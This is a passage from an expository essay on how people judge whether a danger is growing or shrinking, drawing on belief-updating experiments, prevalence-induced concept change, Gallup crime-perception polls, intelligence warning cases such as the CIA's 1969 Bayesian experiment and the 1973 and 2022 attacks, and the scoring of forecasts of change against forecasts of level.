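In these experiments, people compared things that were in front of them or only seconds or minutes apart. To judge whether a risk has risen, people have to compare the present with a memory or a record. Ariely and colleagues expect people's choices to be more coherent when they make them close together in time, have a numerical scale at hand and can easily see how the choices relate to each other. An expert asked today whether a threat has grown since last spring may have none of these advantages.

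Comparing a risk with its own past, however, removes any stable bias about that risk, such as the students' bias about strokes. The experiments may therefore understate how well people judge direction when good records exist, and overstate it when people rely on memory. With records, people can compare last year's evidence with this year's side by side.

### Asking for a rating, a ranking or a ratio

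A *rating*, such as a score from 1 to 10, asks people to judge one risk on its own, a kind of judgment that listeners made badly with tones. Reference points help. Laming reports that people reading a pointer between two marks on a dial could distinguish about ten positions, twice the usual limit, and did no better when offered 20 or 50. A rating scale should therefore be short and name a familiar risk at several points. Because each answer leans towards the previous item, different judges should also see the risks in different orders.

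Numerical estimates of risk also depend on how the question is worded. When asked how many of every 100,000 people with flu die, people typically answered 393. When people were told that 80 million had caught flu and asked how many had died, their answers worked out to 6 per 100,000, the true rate. Across twenty illnesses and injuries, four such wordings produced very different estimates of the death rate but similar rankings, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.83.

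Ranking risks relies on people's demonstrated ability to compare them, and it helps in deciding which danger to tackle first. Judges should be allowed to declare ties, since they do little better than chance on close pairs. But a ranking does not show whether risks are rising or falling. If every danger on a list doubles, the order stays the same, and a danger can move up the list just because others have shrunk.

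A *ratio* is the only one of these answers that gives the size of a difference, but it can be far wrong, as the error on car accidents and diabetes shows. Broad bands, such as "less than double", "two to ten times" and "more than ten times", require no more precision than people have. To learn whether a risk has grown since a stated date, an organization should first show people the evidence from then and now and ask whether the risk is higher, lower or about the same. Only then should it ask for a ratio.

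## How well people notice a danger growing or shrinking

Evidence that a danger has grown or shrunk usually arrives piece by piece rather than as a side-by-side comparison. In experiments, people who receive new evidence mostly revise their beliefs in the right direction, though often too little and sometimes not at all. They do worse when the danger may change while they watch, or when the thing they are looking for becomes rare. In almost every year from 2005 to 2024, most Americans misjudged whether crime was rising or falling.

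### Revising a belief when evidence arrives

Experimenters compare people's revisions of a probability with those given by Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by the *likelihood ratio* of the new evidence, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Coutts (2017), in *Good News and Bad News are Still News*, asked 326 people at New York University how probable it was that certain events had happened, such as a particular dice roll or a top-15% score on a quiz. They then received three hints, one at a time, about whether the event had happened. Each hint had a two-in-three chance of being true, so a "yes" doubled the odds and a "no" halved them. Someone who started at 30% should have gone up to 46% after a "yes" or down to 18% after a "no".

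People's updated probabilities averaged 33.8%, close to the 32.5% that Bayes' rule would have given from the same starting beliefs. But 41% of the updated answers were identical to the ones before, and only 9% of people changed their answer after every hint. Coutts finds that these unchanged answers account for all of the underreaction in the data, so people who did change their answers changed them by about the right amount. Wishful thinking does not explain the pattern, because people updated in much the same way whether or not they stood to win $80 if the event had happened. When someone says that a risk is unchanged, they may not have reacted to the latest evidence.

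People's beliefs can also move in the wrong direction. In Aydogan, Baillon and colleagues' *Signal perception and belief updating* (2017), 157 students in Rotterdam watched repeated spins of a wheel with an unknown mix of yellow and brown, and made bets that revealed what they thought the mix was. According to a model fitted to their bets, the students behaved as if they had missed 65% of the spins and misread 17% of the remaining spins that contradicted their existing belief. By these estimates, of 100 contradicting spins, about 65 would have no effect, 29 would move the belief in the right direction and 6 in the wrong direction.

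The missed spins also make revisions too small. If every mix is equally likely at the start, someone who sees three browns in a row should expect the wheel to be 80% brown. Someone who in effect counts only 35% of each spin would say 67%. Both would say that brown looks more likely than before, so the error badly affects the size of the revision but not its direction.

Evidence about real dangers usually comes in stories, which seem to make people's judgments worse. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) finds that people who received evidence within a story departed further from Bayes' rule than people who saw draws from an urn. They were also more likely to go back to 50% after irrelevant information. Someone who had good reason to be 80% sure of a threat, and who returned to 50% after an irrelevant anecdote, would report a falling risk with no evidence for it.

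### Detecting a change in the danger itself

A real danger may change between one piece of evidence and the next, which makes it harder to judge than Coutts's dice, which had already landed before participants received any hints, or the wheel, whose mix stayed the same throughout. Psychologists study this problem with *regime-shift* tasks, and the best-known experiments are in Cade Massey and George Wu's *Detecting Regime Shifts* (2005). Participants saw red and blue balls drawn one at a time, at first from a mostly red urn. Before each draw, there was a fixed chance that the source would switch permanently to a mostly blue urn. Participants knew this chance and the make-up of both urns, and after each ball they stated the probability that the switch had happened.

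The same evidence can justify very different answers in this task. Suppose the first two balls are blue. If one urn is 60% red and the other 60% blue, and the chance of a switch is 2% per draw, Bayes' rule gives a 7% probability that the source has switched. If the urns are 90% red and 90% blue, and the chance of a switch is 20% per draw, the probability is 96%.

Massey and Wu found that people's answers varied much less between settings than they should have. People overreacted when signals were noisy and switches were rare, and underreacted when signals were clear and switches were common. They call this *system neglect*, because people focus on the signals and give too little weight to the system that produces them. Coutts's participants, by contrast, were slow to react to weak hints. People in Massey and Wu's stable settings failed to allow for how rarely things change, but Coutts's task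 did not require participants to do this.

System neglect implies that people will see false trends when a danger is stable and notice real changes late when it is changing quickly. The number of murders in a small town varies a lot from year to year by chance, while the underlying risk probably changes slowly, so residents will be tempted to see a rise after two bad months. Early in an epidemic, when cases can double within days, people are likely to take too long to accept that the situation has changed. Judging the direction of a danger well requires knowing how noisy the signs are and how often the danger changes, and people tend to ignore both.

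### When threats become rare

Red and blue balls are easy to tell apart, but real observers must also decide what counts as a threat, an assault or an accident, and their standard can shift as the number of cases changes. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 48 Harvard students 800 computer-generated faces for half a second each and asked whether each person was a threat. Other people had already rated the faces, which ranged from very threatening to not very threatening. Half of the first 200 faces came from the threatening end of the range. For some students, that share then fell in steps to 6% by the 351st face and stayed there. For the others, it remained at half.

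Students in the stable group judged a given face the same way at the end as at the beginning. Those who saw fewer threatening faces began to classify as threatening some faces they would earlier have judged harmless. In a similar experiment, 84 students acted as members of an ethics board and reviewed 240 short research proposals. When unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, the students began to reject ambiguous proposals they would earlier have approved.

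Neither warning people nor paying them prevented the shift, although Levari and colleagues tested these remedies only with colored dots that ranged from purple to blue. Students who were told that blue dots would become rarer still came to call more purplish dots blue. In another experiment, the researchers asked some students to keep their answers consistent and offered others $10 as well if they were among the five most consistent. The request alone did not reduce the shift. The payment reduced it but did not eliminate it. In an experiment that made blue dots more common, students became stricter about what they called blue.

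Drift exaggerated the change in opinion after the 2012 debate, but observers who loosen their standard as threats become rarer, and tighten it as threats become more common, will understate change in both directions. They may still get the direction of a large change right. If threatening faces fall from 50 in 100 to 6 in 100, an observer who recognizes all of them would have to call 44 of the 94 other faces threatening before the fall disappeared completely. If threatening faces fall from 50 to 45, wrongly including 5 of the 55 others would hide the fall.

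Levari and colleagues suggest that people judge each face against others they have seen recently, so a neutral face looks menacing when most are mild. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, question whether the effect is universal, since in judgments of body size it seems to occur for women and not for men. They also trained a simple neural network on correctly labelled examples to see if it would behave like the students. It made the opposite error, and in one test it missed 39% of the items in the rare category.

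### What feedback changes

People who learn whether each answer was right make the same kind of error as the network. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the experiment with colored dots online and analyzed results from 51 people. Each person judged 600 dots with feedback after every answer and 600 without it. Both times, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after the first 200 dots. Without feedback, people then called more of the dots blue than before, as in the original experiments, but with feedback they called fewer of them blue and sometimes said that even the bluest dots weren't blue.

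Lyu and colleagues explain this by what people can keep track of. When blue dots become rare, people without feedback notice that they seldom say "blue", suspect that they have become too strict, and start saying it more readily. People with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, and say "blue" less readily. Their threshold for saying "blue" moved, but their ability to tell blue from purple barely changed.

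Researchers have found the same caution in professionals. Radiologists and airport security staff miss a larger share of tumors and weapons when these are rare, and fingerprint examiners who received feedback also became more cautious about declaring a match when matches were rare. Without feedback, the examiners did not shift in either direction, so the loosening of standards that Levari and colleagues found may not apply to every kind of expert.

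Feedback therefore does not make people accurate, but it does change how their error affects a trend. When a danger shrinks, observers who become stricter about what counts as a case will report too steep a fall, while those who become looser may report no fall at all. So feedback helps people judge the direction of a shrinking danger, even though they will probably exaggerate the change. It does little to help them judge the level, because observers who have become too strict will say that the danger has almost gone while still missing cases of it.

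### Whether Americans think crime is rising

The longest real test of perceived direction comes from the polling company Gallup, which since 1989 has regularly asked Americans whether there is more or less crime in the country than a year ago. Lopez and Graham's *Perception and Reality* (2026), a report from the Council on Criminal Justice, a US research organization, compares the answers with crime statistics. In every survey year from 1989 to 2024 except 2000 and 2001, more than half of respondents said crime had gone up. From 2005 to 2024, an average of 69% said so, although crime fell in nearly all of those years.

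USAFacts' *Is crime in the US going up or down?* (2026) reports from FBI figures that the violent crime rate has fallen in all but six years since 1991, and the property crime rate in all but two. Someone who ignored the news and answered "less" every year would have been right far more often than the majority. Victim surveys, which include crimes not reported to the police, show the same long decline.

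Even the two exceptions are poor evidence that the public noticed a fall in crime. The share who said crime was up reached its low of 42% in 2001, but Lopez and Graham note that crimes other than homicide were not declining between 2000 and 2001. Gallup attributes the low to the aftermath of the 11 September attacks, when Americans rallied together and rated national conditions more favorably.

Changes in the answers do give some information about the direction of crime. As crime fell during the 1990s, the share who said it was rising dropped from 89% in 1992 to the 2001 low. Lopez and Graham also find that the share tends to follow large swings in homicide. They think this is because homicide is the most serious crime and gets the most media attention. The share fell from 77% in Gallup's 2023 poll to 64% a year later, while homicides were falling. Thus the majority can be wrong about the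 direction of crime even when the size of that majority is changing in the same direction as crime. If people have a stable lean towards "more crime", comparing answers from different years removes some of it.

That lean matters for the claim that direction is easier to judge than level. A stable bias cancels only when someone compares two estimates, but Gallup's respondents formed a single impression of whether things were getting worse, and that impression had its own bias. People can answer a question about change without comparing two estimates.

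People are less pessimistic about local crime than about national crime, probably because they have some experience of it. On average, the share who said that crime was rising was about 20 points lower for their own area than for the country. But local opinion did not reflect the biggest change. Between 2019 and 2020 the homicide rate rose by 31%, while the share who saw more crime locally fell from 43% to 38%. Among Republicans, the share jumped from 38% to 67% in the following year's poll, according to Gallup, after the FBI had published the 2020 murder figures. Joe Biden, a Democrat, had also become president by then, so the jump may reflect the news, the election or both.

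Recent polls show how much politics can affect judgments of direction. Gallup's *Crime in U.S. Seen as Less Serious for Second Straight Year* (2025) reported that 49% of Americans thought crime had risen, 15 points fewer than in 2024. Asher's *Americans' Perceptions Of Crime Are Starting to Reflect Reality* (2026) reports that the figure fell to 46% in 2026, the lowest since 2001. Crime was in fact falling. USAFacts reports that the violent crime rate fell 9.7% in 2025 and the property crime rate fell 12.8%, and CBS News' *Violent crime victimization fell 25% in 2025 over prior year* (2026) reports a larger fall in the national survey of victims.

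But most of the improvement in opinion came from people who changed their answers when the presidency changed hands. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans who saw crime rising fell from 90% to 35%, while the share of Democrats rose from 29% to 45%. Asher finds that supporters of the party out of power are usually more likely to see crime rising, with only 5 exceptions in the last 32 survey years. The public's answer became more accurate mostly because more people had a partisan reason for optimism. The earlier improvement, from 2023 to 2024, came largely from Democrats, according to Gallup's *Crime* page.

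Lopez and Graham's statistical analysis is compatible with this, even though party membership had no significant effect on perceived crime once they accounted for other factors. They pooled about 7,500 people surveyed between 2009 and 2021, under presidents of both parties, so a party effect that reverses with each change of president would largely cancel out. Approval of the president, which reverses within each party at the same time, did have an effect, with those who approved having 55% lower odds of saying that crime was up nationally. Lopez and Graham caution that some people may approve of a president because they think crime is down.

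The odds of saying that national crime was up also rose by about 30% with each additional type of crime that a respondent's household had suffered. The violent crime rate in the respondent's county made no significant difference, although the property crime rate did. A burglary at home is weak evidence about whether burglary has risen nationally since last year.

Some of the disagreement between the public and the statistics may come from the wording of the survey question. Asher points out that it does not define crime, so one person may be thinking of murder and another of car break-ins. This ambiguity doesn't explain wrong answers in years when nearly every kind of crime fell, but it makes answers hard to score in years when some kinds rose and others fell. The question also offers only "more" and "less" as answers, and in 2025 just 8% of respondents volunteered that crime was about the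 same.

### The belief that people are getting worse

Answers to Gallup's crime question resemble answers to survey questions about morality. In *The Illusion of Moral Decline* (2023), Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert collected 177 questions from US surveys between 1949 and 2019 that asked whether people's morals had changed. On 84% of those questions, most respondents said that morality had declined. Surveys in dozens of other countries gave similar results.

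To check whether morality had declined, Mastroianni and Gilbert gathered 107 survey questions that had been asked repeatedly between 1965 and 2020. The questions were about how people were behaving at the time, such as whether others had treated the respondent with respect the day before. If each generation had behaved worse than the last, the answers should have become steadily more negative, but they hardly changed. People asked directly about the trend nevertheless said that morality had declined.

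Mastroianni and Gilbert attribute the gap to two biases. People hear more about bad behavior than good, so the present looks bad. Bad memories also fade or lose their emotional force faster than good ones, so the past looks better than it seemed at the time. Both errors lead people to see a decline. If they are right, the illusion should weaken when people have better information or no memories of the earlier period. It did weaken, vanish or reverse when the researchers asked about people whom respondents knew well, or about times before the respondents were born.

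Flat reports of respect could also conceal a change. If behavior had become worse and people had come to expect less of each other, they might report as much respect as ever. They might also do so if behavior had improved and people had become quicker to take offence, as the experiments on faces suggest. Questions about specific acts leave less room for shifting standards than questions about "morals", but "respect" still depends on a standard. The evidence strongly supports the claim that people perceive decline whatever is happening, though it is weaker evidence that nothing has changed.

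### Conditions for trusting a perceived direction

Feedback on earlier judgments can help people keep a consistent standard, but Gallup's respondents mostly don't get any. In a second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes, Lyu and colleagues found that people who had already done the task with feedback did not loosen their standard for at least the next few hundred judgments after the feedback stopped. Complete feedback is seldom available in real work, so the researchers propose mixing a limited number of cases with known answers into an expert's normal caseload. They note that nobody yet knows the effects of such partial feedback. For dangers that almost never occur, there may be no cases with known answers.

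A written definition also helps if it settles borderline cases and doesn't rely on judges' determination to be consistent, which failed in the experiments on dots. "Was anyone killed?" leaves much less room for a shifting standard than "was this person a threat?". New kinds of case will still raise doubts, so an organization can measure the drift directly by giving this year's judges some of last year's cases, without dates and mixed in with new ones. Suppose last year's judges classified 20 of 100 reports as serious, and this year's judges classify 30 of 100 new reports as serious. If they also classify 30 of last year's 100 reports as serious, the standard has changed, and the apparent rise is not evidence that the danger has grown. If they classify 20 of the old reports as serious, as last year's judges did, then more of the new reports are serious by the same standard.

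None of these checks is possible without a written record from the earlier date. It should contain the evidence available then and people's judgment of it, given in answer to a question that the organization repeats in the same words. But a record cannot make up for a poor question. Since 1965, Gallup has asked Americans whether they would be scared to go out on foot by themselves after dark in any area up to a mile from where they live. The share who say yes has fallen a long way from its peak of 48% in 1982, broadly in line with the fall in violent crime. Yet it reached its lowest point in 2020, when homicides rose by 31%.

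## How intelligence warning reads indicators for change

Intelligence analysts who watch for a surprise attack list in advance what an enemy preparing for war would do. They then record which of those things they see and compare the situation with what is normal. Opinion polls, by contrast, ask people for an overall impression of whether a danger has grown. The list makes it easier to tell that a threat has grown, but analysts who agree that it has can still disagree widely about how probable war is.

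### Listing the signs of an attack

*Indications and warning* is the practice of watching for steps that might come before a war. Cynthia Grabo, who did this work for the US Department of Defense for thirty years, traces it in *Warning Intelligence* (1987) to the late 1940s, when the Soviet blockade of Berlin and other threats led American agencies to list such steps. Each step is an *indicator*. When analysts find that one is happening, they have an *indication*, which is by definition a symptom and not a certainty.

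The most useful indicators are military. Analysts ask whether the other country is mobilizing, whether its units have left their bases for forward positions, how far along it is in stockpiling supplies, and whether it has tightened security in unusual ways. Political indicators, such as hostile propaganda, are harder to use. Analysts can't count them the way they count tanks, governments can easily fake them, and a country planning a surprise may show none at all. Before Pearl Harbor, Japan avoided political moves that might have made the United States expect an attack on Hawaii.

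Indications mean little to someone who doesn't know what is normal. A tank division leaving its barracks is a strong indication in a month when it usually stays there, but a weak one during yearly maneuvers. Analysts therefore depend on years of peacetime records. Grabo notes that a specialist in an obscure subject may be the first to notice something abnormal. Filing each item under the date of the event also helps, because a report that took a month to arrive would otherwise look like a new development.

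A list of indicators made in advance keeps the standard steady, much as a written definition does for judges who might otherwise loosen or tighten theirs, but it does not keep the collection effort steady. Once officials suspect a crisis, they collect more, and Grabo describes the flood of reports that follows from foreign governments, journalists, patriotic citizens and cranks. Analysts will then tick more items on the list even if the other army has done nothing new. One way to allow for this drift in the measure is to ask how many of the new indications the agency would have picked up with last month's effort.

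### Slow build-ups, exercises and false alarms

Grabo warns that signs of an attack may dwindle as it approaches, because the largest and most visible troop movements often finish well before the attack, and the last steps are easier to hide. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had moved to the border in early May and waited there for over three months. An analyst comparing their positions in August with those in July would have seen little change, but a comparison with April would have been alarming. Comparing each week only with the week before makes a slow build-up look normal, so analysts need a fixed reference date from before the tension began.

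Military exercises pose a different problem, because an army practicing an attack does most of what an army preparing one does. Grabo writes that one of the simplest deceptions is to call a deployment an exercise, and finds that the same tricks work repeatedly, even on countries that use them. Genuine exercises can also mislead observers, even when no one intends it, because each one that ends peacefully makes the next look routine.

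False alarms dull attention in much the same way. Early in the Second World War, an officer in German counterintelligence told the Dutch military attaché in Berlin when Hitler planned to attack Western Europe. The warnings were accurate when he gave them, but Hitler kept postponing, often at the last minute, and neither the Dutch nor the French alerted their forces for the attack that came on 10 May 1940. A missed date is good evidence that the timing was hard to predict, but much weaker evidence that an attack will never come. Grabo therefore wants officials to treat any forecast of timing as rough, and not to relax when the predicted day passes without an attack.

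Some warnings that look like false alarms were correct. If a government heeds a warning and the enemy then calls off the attack, the warning looks wrong. Grabo observes that people usually cannot prove that a warning averted a disaster, so anyone who scores past warnings will probably count some successes as failures.

### The CIA's experiment of September 1969

A list of indicators doesn't show how much each one should count. In 1969 the CIA tested a method for deciding this during a real crisis. Soviet and Chinese troops had clashed on their border that spring, and in August several intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably launch a major attack within a month. *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, by Charles Fisk, reports that on 30 August six senior analysts from six CIA offices each estimated the probability that the attack would come in September. Their estimates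 ranged from 20% to 85%. In odds, the highest was about 23 times the lowest.

Each week the analysts then restated the probability after reading the latest intelligence, which produced what Fisk calls an intuitive track. They also listed the events of the past week that had influenced them, and the organizers merged these lists into one, trying to remove duplicates. For every event, each analyst estimated how probable it would have been if the Soviet Union was going to attack, and how probable if it was not. The analyst's new probability of war was then calculated with Bayes' theorem from their previous odds and the likelihood ratio of each event, so they did not have to judge it directly. The result became the starting point for the next week, and the series formed a computed track.

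In one of Fisk's example events, Moscow called up no reservists during the week. The probabilities here are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose Analyst D thought a week without call-ups had a 40% chance of happening if an attack was coming and a 90% chance if it was not. The likelihood ratio is 0.40 / 0.90, or 0.44. Analyst D started with a 25% probability of attack, which is odds of 1 to 3, or 0.33. The new odds are 0.33 × 0.44, or 0.15, which is a probability of 13%. If all six analysts had judged the event this way, their probabilities would have changed as follows.

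| Analyst | Actual starting probability | After the invented update |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 10% |
| B | 85% | 72% |
| C | 40% | 23% |
| D | 25% | 13% |
| E | 35% | 19% |
| F | 20% | 10% |

Every analyst's log-odds fall by 0.81, so Analyst B's odds are still 23 times Analyst A's. Evidence that everyone reads alike moves everyone in the same direction but doesn't change the ratio of their odds. It takes a lot of such evidence to make the difference unimportant. After six events of the same strength, Analyst B would be at 4% and Analyst A at 0.2%, and both would think an attack very unlikely.

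The real calculation was more complicated, because the analysts disagreed about whether some events had happened and gave a probability for that too. Such doubt can remove most of an event's effect on the estimate. Suppose Analyst D was only 80% sure that there had been no call-ups. With the same invented figures, the probability of an attack is 13% without call-ups and 67% with them. Weighting the two by 80% and 20% gives 24%, hardly lower than the original 25%.

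No attack came. For five of the six analysts, the computed estimates had been lower than the intuitive ones all month, so in hindsight an official would have done better to rely on the computed estimates. For Analyst B, who had started at 85%, the computed estimates were always higher.

A falling estimate that month did not necessarily mean that the danger was receding, because the question had a fixed deadline and the probability would have fallen in quiet weeks even if the daily danger had stayed the same. The analysts may also have had different events in mind, which would help explain why their estimates began so far apart. Fisk variously describes the event as an attempt to destroy China's nuclear capabilities, a nuclear attack and a war.

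### What one quiet month could prove

The likelihood ratio can also measure how strongly the outcome favored the computed tracks. Suppose an analyst's computed probability of an attack was 10% and the intuitive one was 20%. No attack occurred, an outcome with a probability of 90% under the computed figure and 80% under the intuitive one. The ratio is 1.1, which is almost no evidence for one figure over the other. Five analysts with the same result add little, because they were all forecasting one event from one list. Any procedure that merely lowered the estimates would have passed the same test.

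Supporters of the method expected it to do better in either case, giving a lower track when no attack was coming and a higher one when an attack was. Analyst B was a counterexample to the first expectation, and the second went untested. Jack Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, explains why trials on current events seldom settle the matter. Next week's situation is usually much like today's, so a forecast of no change is usually right. A warning method has to be judged by whether it predicts the rare sudden changes without constant false alarms, and nobody can pick out in advance the crises that will come as a surprise.

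Zlotnick's alternative is to replay past crises using the likelihoods that analysts would have given at the time. In a replay of the weeks before the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, the odds were more than 3 to 1 against missiles in mid-September and had moved to even by the end of the first week of October, about a week before the discovery. An official following those figures would have seen the danger grow quickly, though the calculation never made missiles more likely than not. But people who replay a crisis know how it ended, which may affect how they weigh the evidence.

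The 1969 experiment had the more modest benefit of recording how each analyst judged the evidence. Before it, analysts accused one another of ignoring crucial facts, and nobody could check because there was no record of who had considered what. The weekly estimates showed, for example, that Analyst B had treated a visit to Beijing by the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, as irrelevant, while Analyst E had taken it as a strong sign that there would be no war. The analysts could then argue about what the visit meant rather than vaguely about the level of risk. Fisk calls this an accounting system for analysis. It also ensured that all six analysts considered the same events, which had not happened before.

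### The Middle East reports of the 1970s

The CIA's Office of Political Research later used the method in regular reports on possible wars, including one between Israel and its neighbors. Nicholas Schweitzer, in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, describes the Middle East series, which ran from autumn 1974 to June 1976. Analysts submitted recent evidence, a coordinator combined it into one list, and each analyst, working alone, then judged every item. They considered four hypotheses about the next 30 days: no major hostilities, a Syrian attack, an Israeli attack, and an Egyptian withdrawal from the disengagement agreement with Israel. At the start, analysts generally gave "no hostilities" a probability between 70% and 95%.

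Most items moved the figures very little. In Schweitzer's simplified example, an analyst gives a 10% chance that Israel is planning a major offensive against Syria. The Israeli finance minister then says that the economy is one of war and scarcity. The analyst puts the chance of such a statement at 99% if an offensive is coming and 80% if it is not, so the estimate rises from 10% to 12%. Ten items of that strength would raise it from 10% to 48%. The method therefore lets many small signs outweigh a large one, but it can also count the same evidence more than once. If the ten items are all versions of one speech, they are one piece of evidence and the estimate should stay near 12%.

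Because each report looked 30 days ahead, successive reports covered periods of equal length, and the deadline effect of 1969 disappeared. But evidence about one 30-day period may not apply to the next, so the office discarded old evaluations and recalculated each time from the analysts' original hunches, using only a fixed span of recent evidence. The analysts revised those hunches from time to time. The level in each report therefore depended heavily on a hunch, while changes in level between revisions of the hunches came from the evidence.

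Schweitzer also saw that reports tend to mention things that happen and ignore things that don't. An unremarkable week may be good evidence of peace, but it leaves nothing to evaluate. When necessary, the office therefore added an item to the list for how likely it was, under each hypothesis, that only the listed events would occur.

The reports included a second chart, on which the participants gave their hunches on a related question under their own names. Some analysts were hawks and others doves, but once each had settled on a position, their lines rose and fell together fairly consistently. Schweitzer thought the chart was a good barometer of change. But the lines of judges who have different stable biases and read the same news would probably move together whether or not the judges were right about the direction, and Schweitzer gives only a general impression of how closely the lines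 matched.

No war of the kinds under study broke out during the reporting period. The computed probabilities moved towards "no hostilities" sooner than the analysts' judgments did, but Schweitzer accepts that the method's predictive value would remain unclear until it was tested against an actual attack.

### Egypt and Syria in 1973

A year before those reports began, Egypt and Syria surprised both Israeli and American intelligence by attacking Israel on 6 October 1973. Israel had watched their forces mass along the Suez Canal and opposite the Golan Heights. But Egypt presented its movements as an exercise, and had repeatedly called up reservists that year and sent them home. In the spring, similar activity had led Israel to mobilize some of its forces, and no attack had followed. Israeli military intelligence also believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft able to strike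 deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. On 5 October the agency's chief still thought war improbable, although the Soviet Union had begun flying its advisers' families out of both countries.

Zlotnick explains how troop movements can leave an analyst's odds almost unchanged. They are evidence of an invasion only to the extent that they are more likely if one is coming. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a country will move troops to the border with a probability of 90% if it is going to invade, 80% if it only wants to frighten its neighbor, and 10% if it wants neither. At first, if the country isn't going to invade, there is a 10% chance that it wants to frighten its neighbor. The probability of troop movements without an invasion is then 17%, and the likelihood ratio is 5.3 (90% divided by 17%). After weeks of threats, that 10% chance has risen to 95%,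 so the probability of troop movements without an invasion is 76.5% and the ratio is only 1.2. The same movement is therefore much weaker evidence of invasion late in a crisis, when a bluff is the most likely alternative.

In 1973, Israeli analysts saw that their neighbors' forces had become more ready for war, but they misjudged intent and took the activity for an exercise. If an exercise explains each new movement as well as an attack would, every likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the estimated risk stays about the same. The analysts therefore got the direction of the military indicators right but missed the change in risk.

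A stable bias won't fully cancel in a comparison if it also affects how analysts treat new evidence. According to Zlotnick, analysts' opinions of a hypothesis affect which reports they believe. Some may have doubted Cuban refugees' reports of missiles near Havana because the analysts thought the Soviet Union would never do anything so foolish. An analyst who dismisses new evidence because the risk seems low will get the direction wrong as well as the level.

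### Ukraine in 2022

In spring 2021 Russia massed troops near the Ukrainian border and then announced that they were returning to base. When the numbers grew again that autumn, the build-up could have been taken for a repeat. Moscow denied any plan to invade, and it described its deployments in Belarus the following February as part of a joint exercise. American officials nevertheless warned publicly, and increasingly firmly, of an attack. In early December 2021 they disclosed an estimate that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. On 18 February 2022 President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade. The invasion began on 24 February.

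The French and German services saw the same build-up and largely doubted that a full-scale invasion would follow. Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, later said that the French services had expected the conquest of Ukraine to be monstrously costly and thought Russia had other options. The services judged the direction of the build-up correctly but, like the Israelis in 1973, misjudged intent, partly because war looked like a bad choice for the other side. Grabo describes this as a common error, in which analysts expect foreign leaders to behave as they themselves would and dismiss an attack as irrational.

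American analysts had evidence that distinguished an invasion from a bluff. According to officials' later accounts, it included intelligence on Russia's war plans. In late January, officials also reported that Russia had moved blood supplies for the wounded towards the border. An army that only wants to frighten its neighbor has little use for blood near the front, although a thorough bluff might include it. A bluff is much less likely to include blood supplies than another tank battalion, so the blood supplies can have a much higher likelihood ratio.

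In *Beyond the Binary*, Ikani (2025) proposes judging a warning separately on the quality of its analysis, how well it reached the people who needed it, and how receptive they were. Israel's failure in 1973 was mainly one of analysis. In 2022 American analysts correctly predicted that Russia would attack Ukraine, and the warning was public, but receptiveness to it varied. President Zelensky urged Ukrainians in January not to panic, and Ikani lists the invasion as a strategic surprise only "to some actors". Many American officials also misjudged the strength of the two armies, expecting Kyiv to fall within days.

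People study warnings mostly after an attack, so these two cases don't show how often a build-up ends in war. To estimate that, we would also have to count build-ups that ended without an attack, such as Russia's in spring 2021 and the times in 1973 when Egypt called up reservists and then sent them home.

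## How forecasts of change score against forecasts of level

Analysts who warn of wars can rarely check their record, because wars are few and a forecast of no change is usually right. But some forecasters have answered hundreds of questions about armed conflict, politics and economics whose outcomes are now known, so others can score them. They score much better when predicting how things will stand than when predicting how things will change, partly because of how the scores work.

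### Counting correct directions

The simplest score is the share of forecasts that get the direction right, but a high score is easy to get when little changes. Suppose that violence rises in 6 of 100 districts next month, falls in 4 and stays the same in 90. A forecaster who predicts no change everywhere is right 90% of the time. A second forecaster predicts rises in eight districts and no change in the rest. Violence rises in four of those eight and stays the same in the other four, so she is also right 90% of the time, even though she predicted four of the six rises and he predicted none.

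Researchers therefore compare forecasters with a *no-change baseline*, the forecast that things will stay as they are, rather than with a coin toss. It also helps to report separately the share of real rises that the forecaster predicted (here 67%) and the share of predicted rises that happened (50%).

Counting correct directions treats a rise from 100 deaths to 101 the same as a rise from 100 to 1,000. The count also depends on how small a change must be to be called "unchanged". Some scores therefore measure the size of the error and add a penalty if the forecast change had the wrong sign. The table shows how such a score works when deaths fall from 100 this month to 90 next month. The penalty in this score equals the size of the forecast change, so a forecast of no change gets no penalty.

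| Forecast | Forecast change | Error | Squared error | Direction | Error plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | +10 | 20 | 400 | wrong | 30 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 100 | no change | 10 |
| 80 | −20 | 10 | 100 | right | 10 |
| 60 | −40 | 30 | 900 | right | 30 |

The forecast of 110 has a lower squared error than the forecast of 60, although only the forecast of 60 had the right direction. The penalty makes their scores equal.

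### Two names for the same error

The forecast of 110 deaths can look good or bad depending on how someone describes it. As a forecast of level, it was 20 deaths too high. As a forecast of change, it was +10 when the truth was −10, which is also an error of 20. This always happens when forecasters know the present count. If the count is y₀ now, the forecast is f and the outcome is y, then:

error in the change = (f − y₀) − (y − y₀) = f − y = error in the level

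The squared errors are identical, at 400 each, because a forecast of change is a forecast of level minus the current level, which is already known.

Level forecasts look better because levels tend to persist, so they differ far more from place to place than they change from month to month. Suppose monthly death counts across many countries have a standard deviation of 300, the changes from month to month average zero with a standard deviation of 20, and the typical forecast error is 20 deaths. The squared error of 400 is 0.4% of the variance in levels (90,000), so a researcher could report that the forecasts explain 99.6% of the variation in levels. But the variance in changes is also 400, so the same forecasts explain none of the variation in change. Using last month's figures as the forecast would have been just as accurate.

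The equivalence also holds for yes-or-no questions. Asking whether deaths will rise is the same as asking whether they will exceed the present count of 100. That count is usually near the middle of the range of possible outcomes, so the probability of a rise is often close to 50%.

None of this applies when nobody knows the present level. The probability of human extinction, for example, has no monthly count to subtract from a forecast, so a judge has to estimate both the present and the later risk, as in the model of two reports.

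### Predicting escalation in Africa

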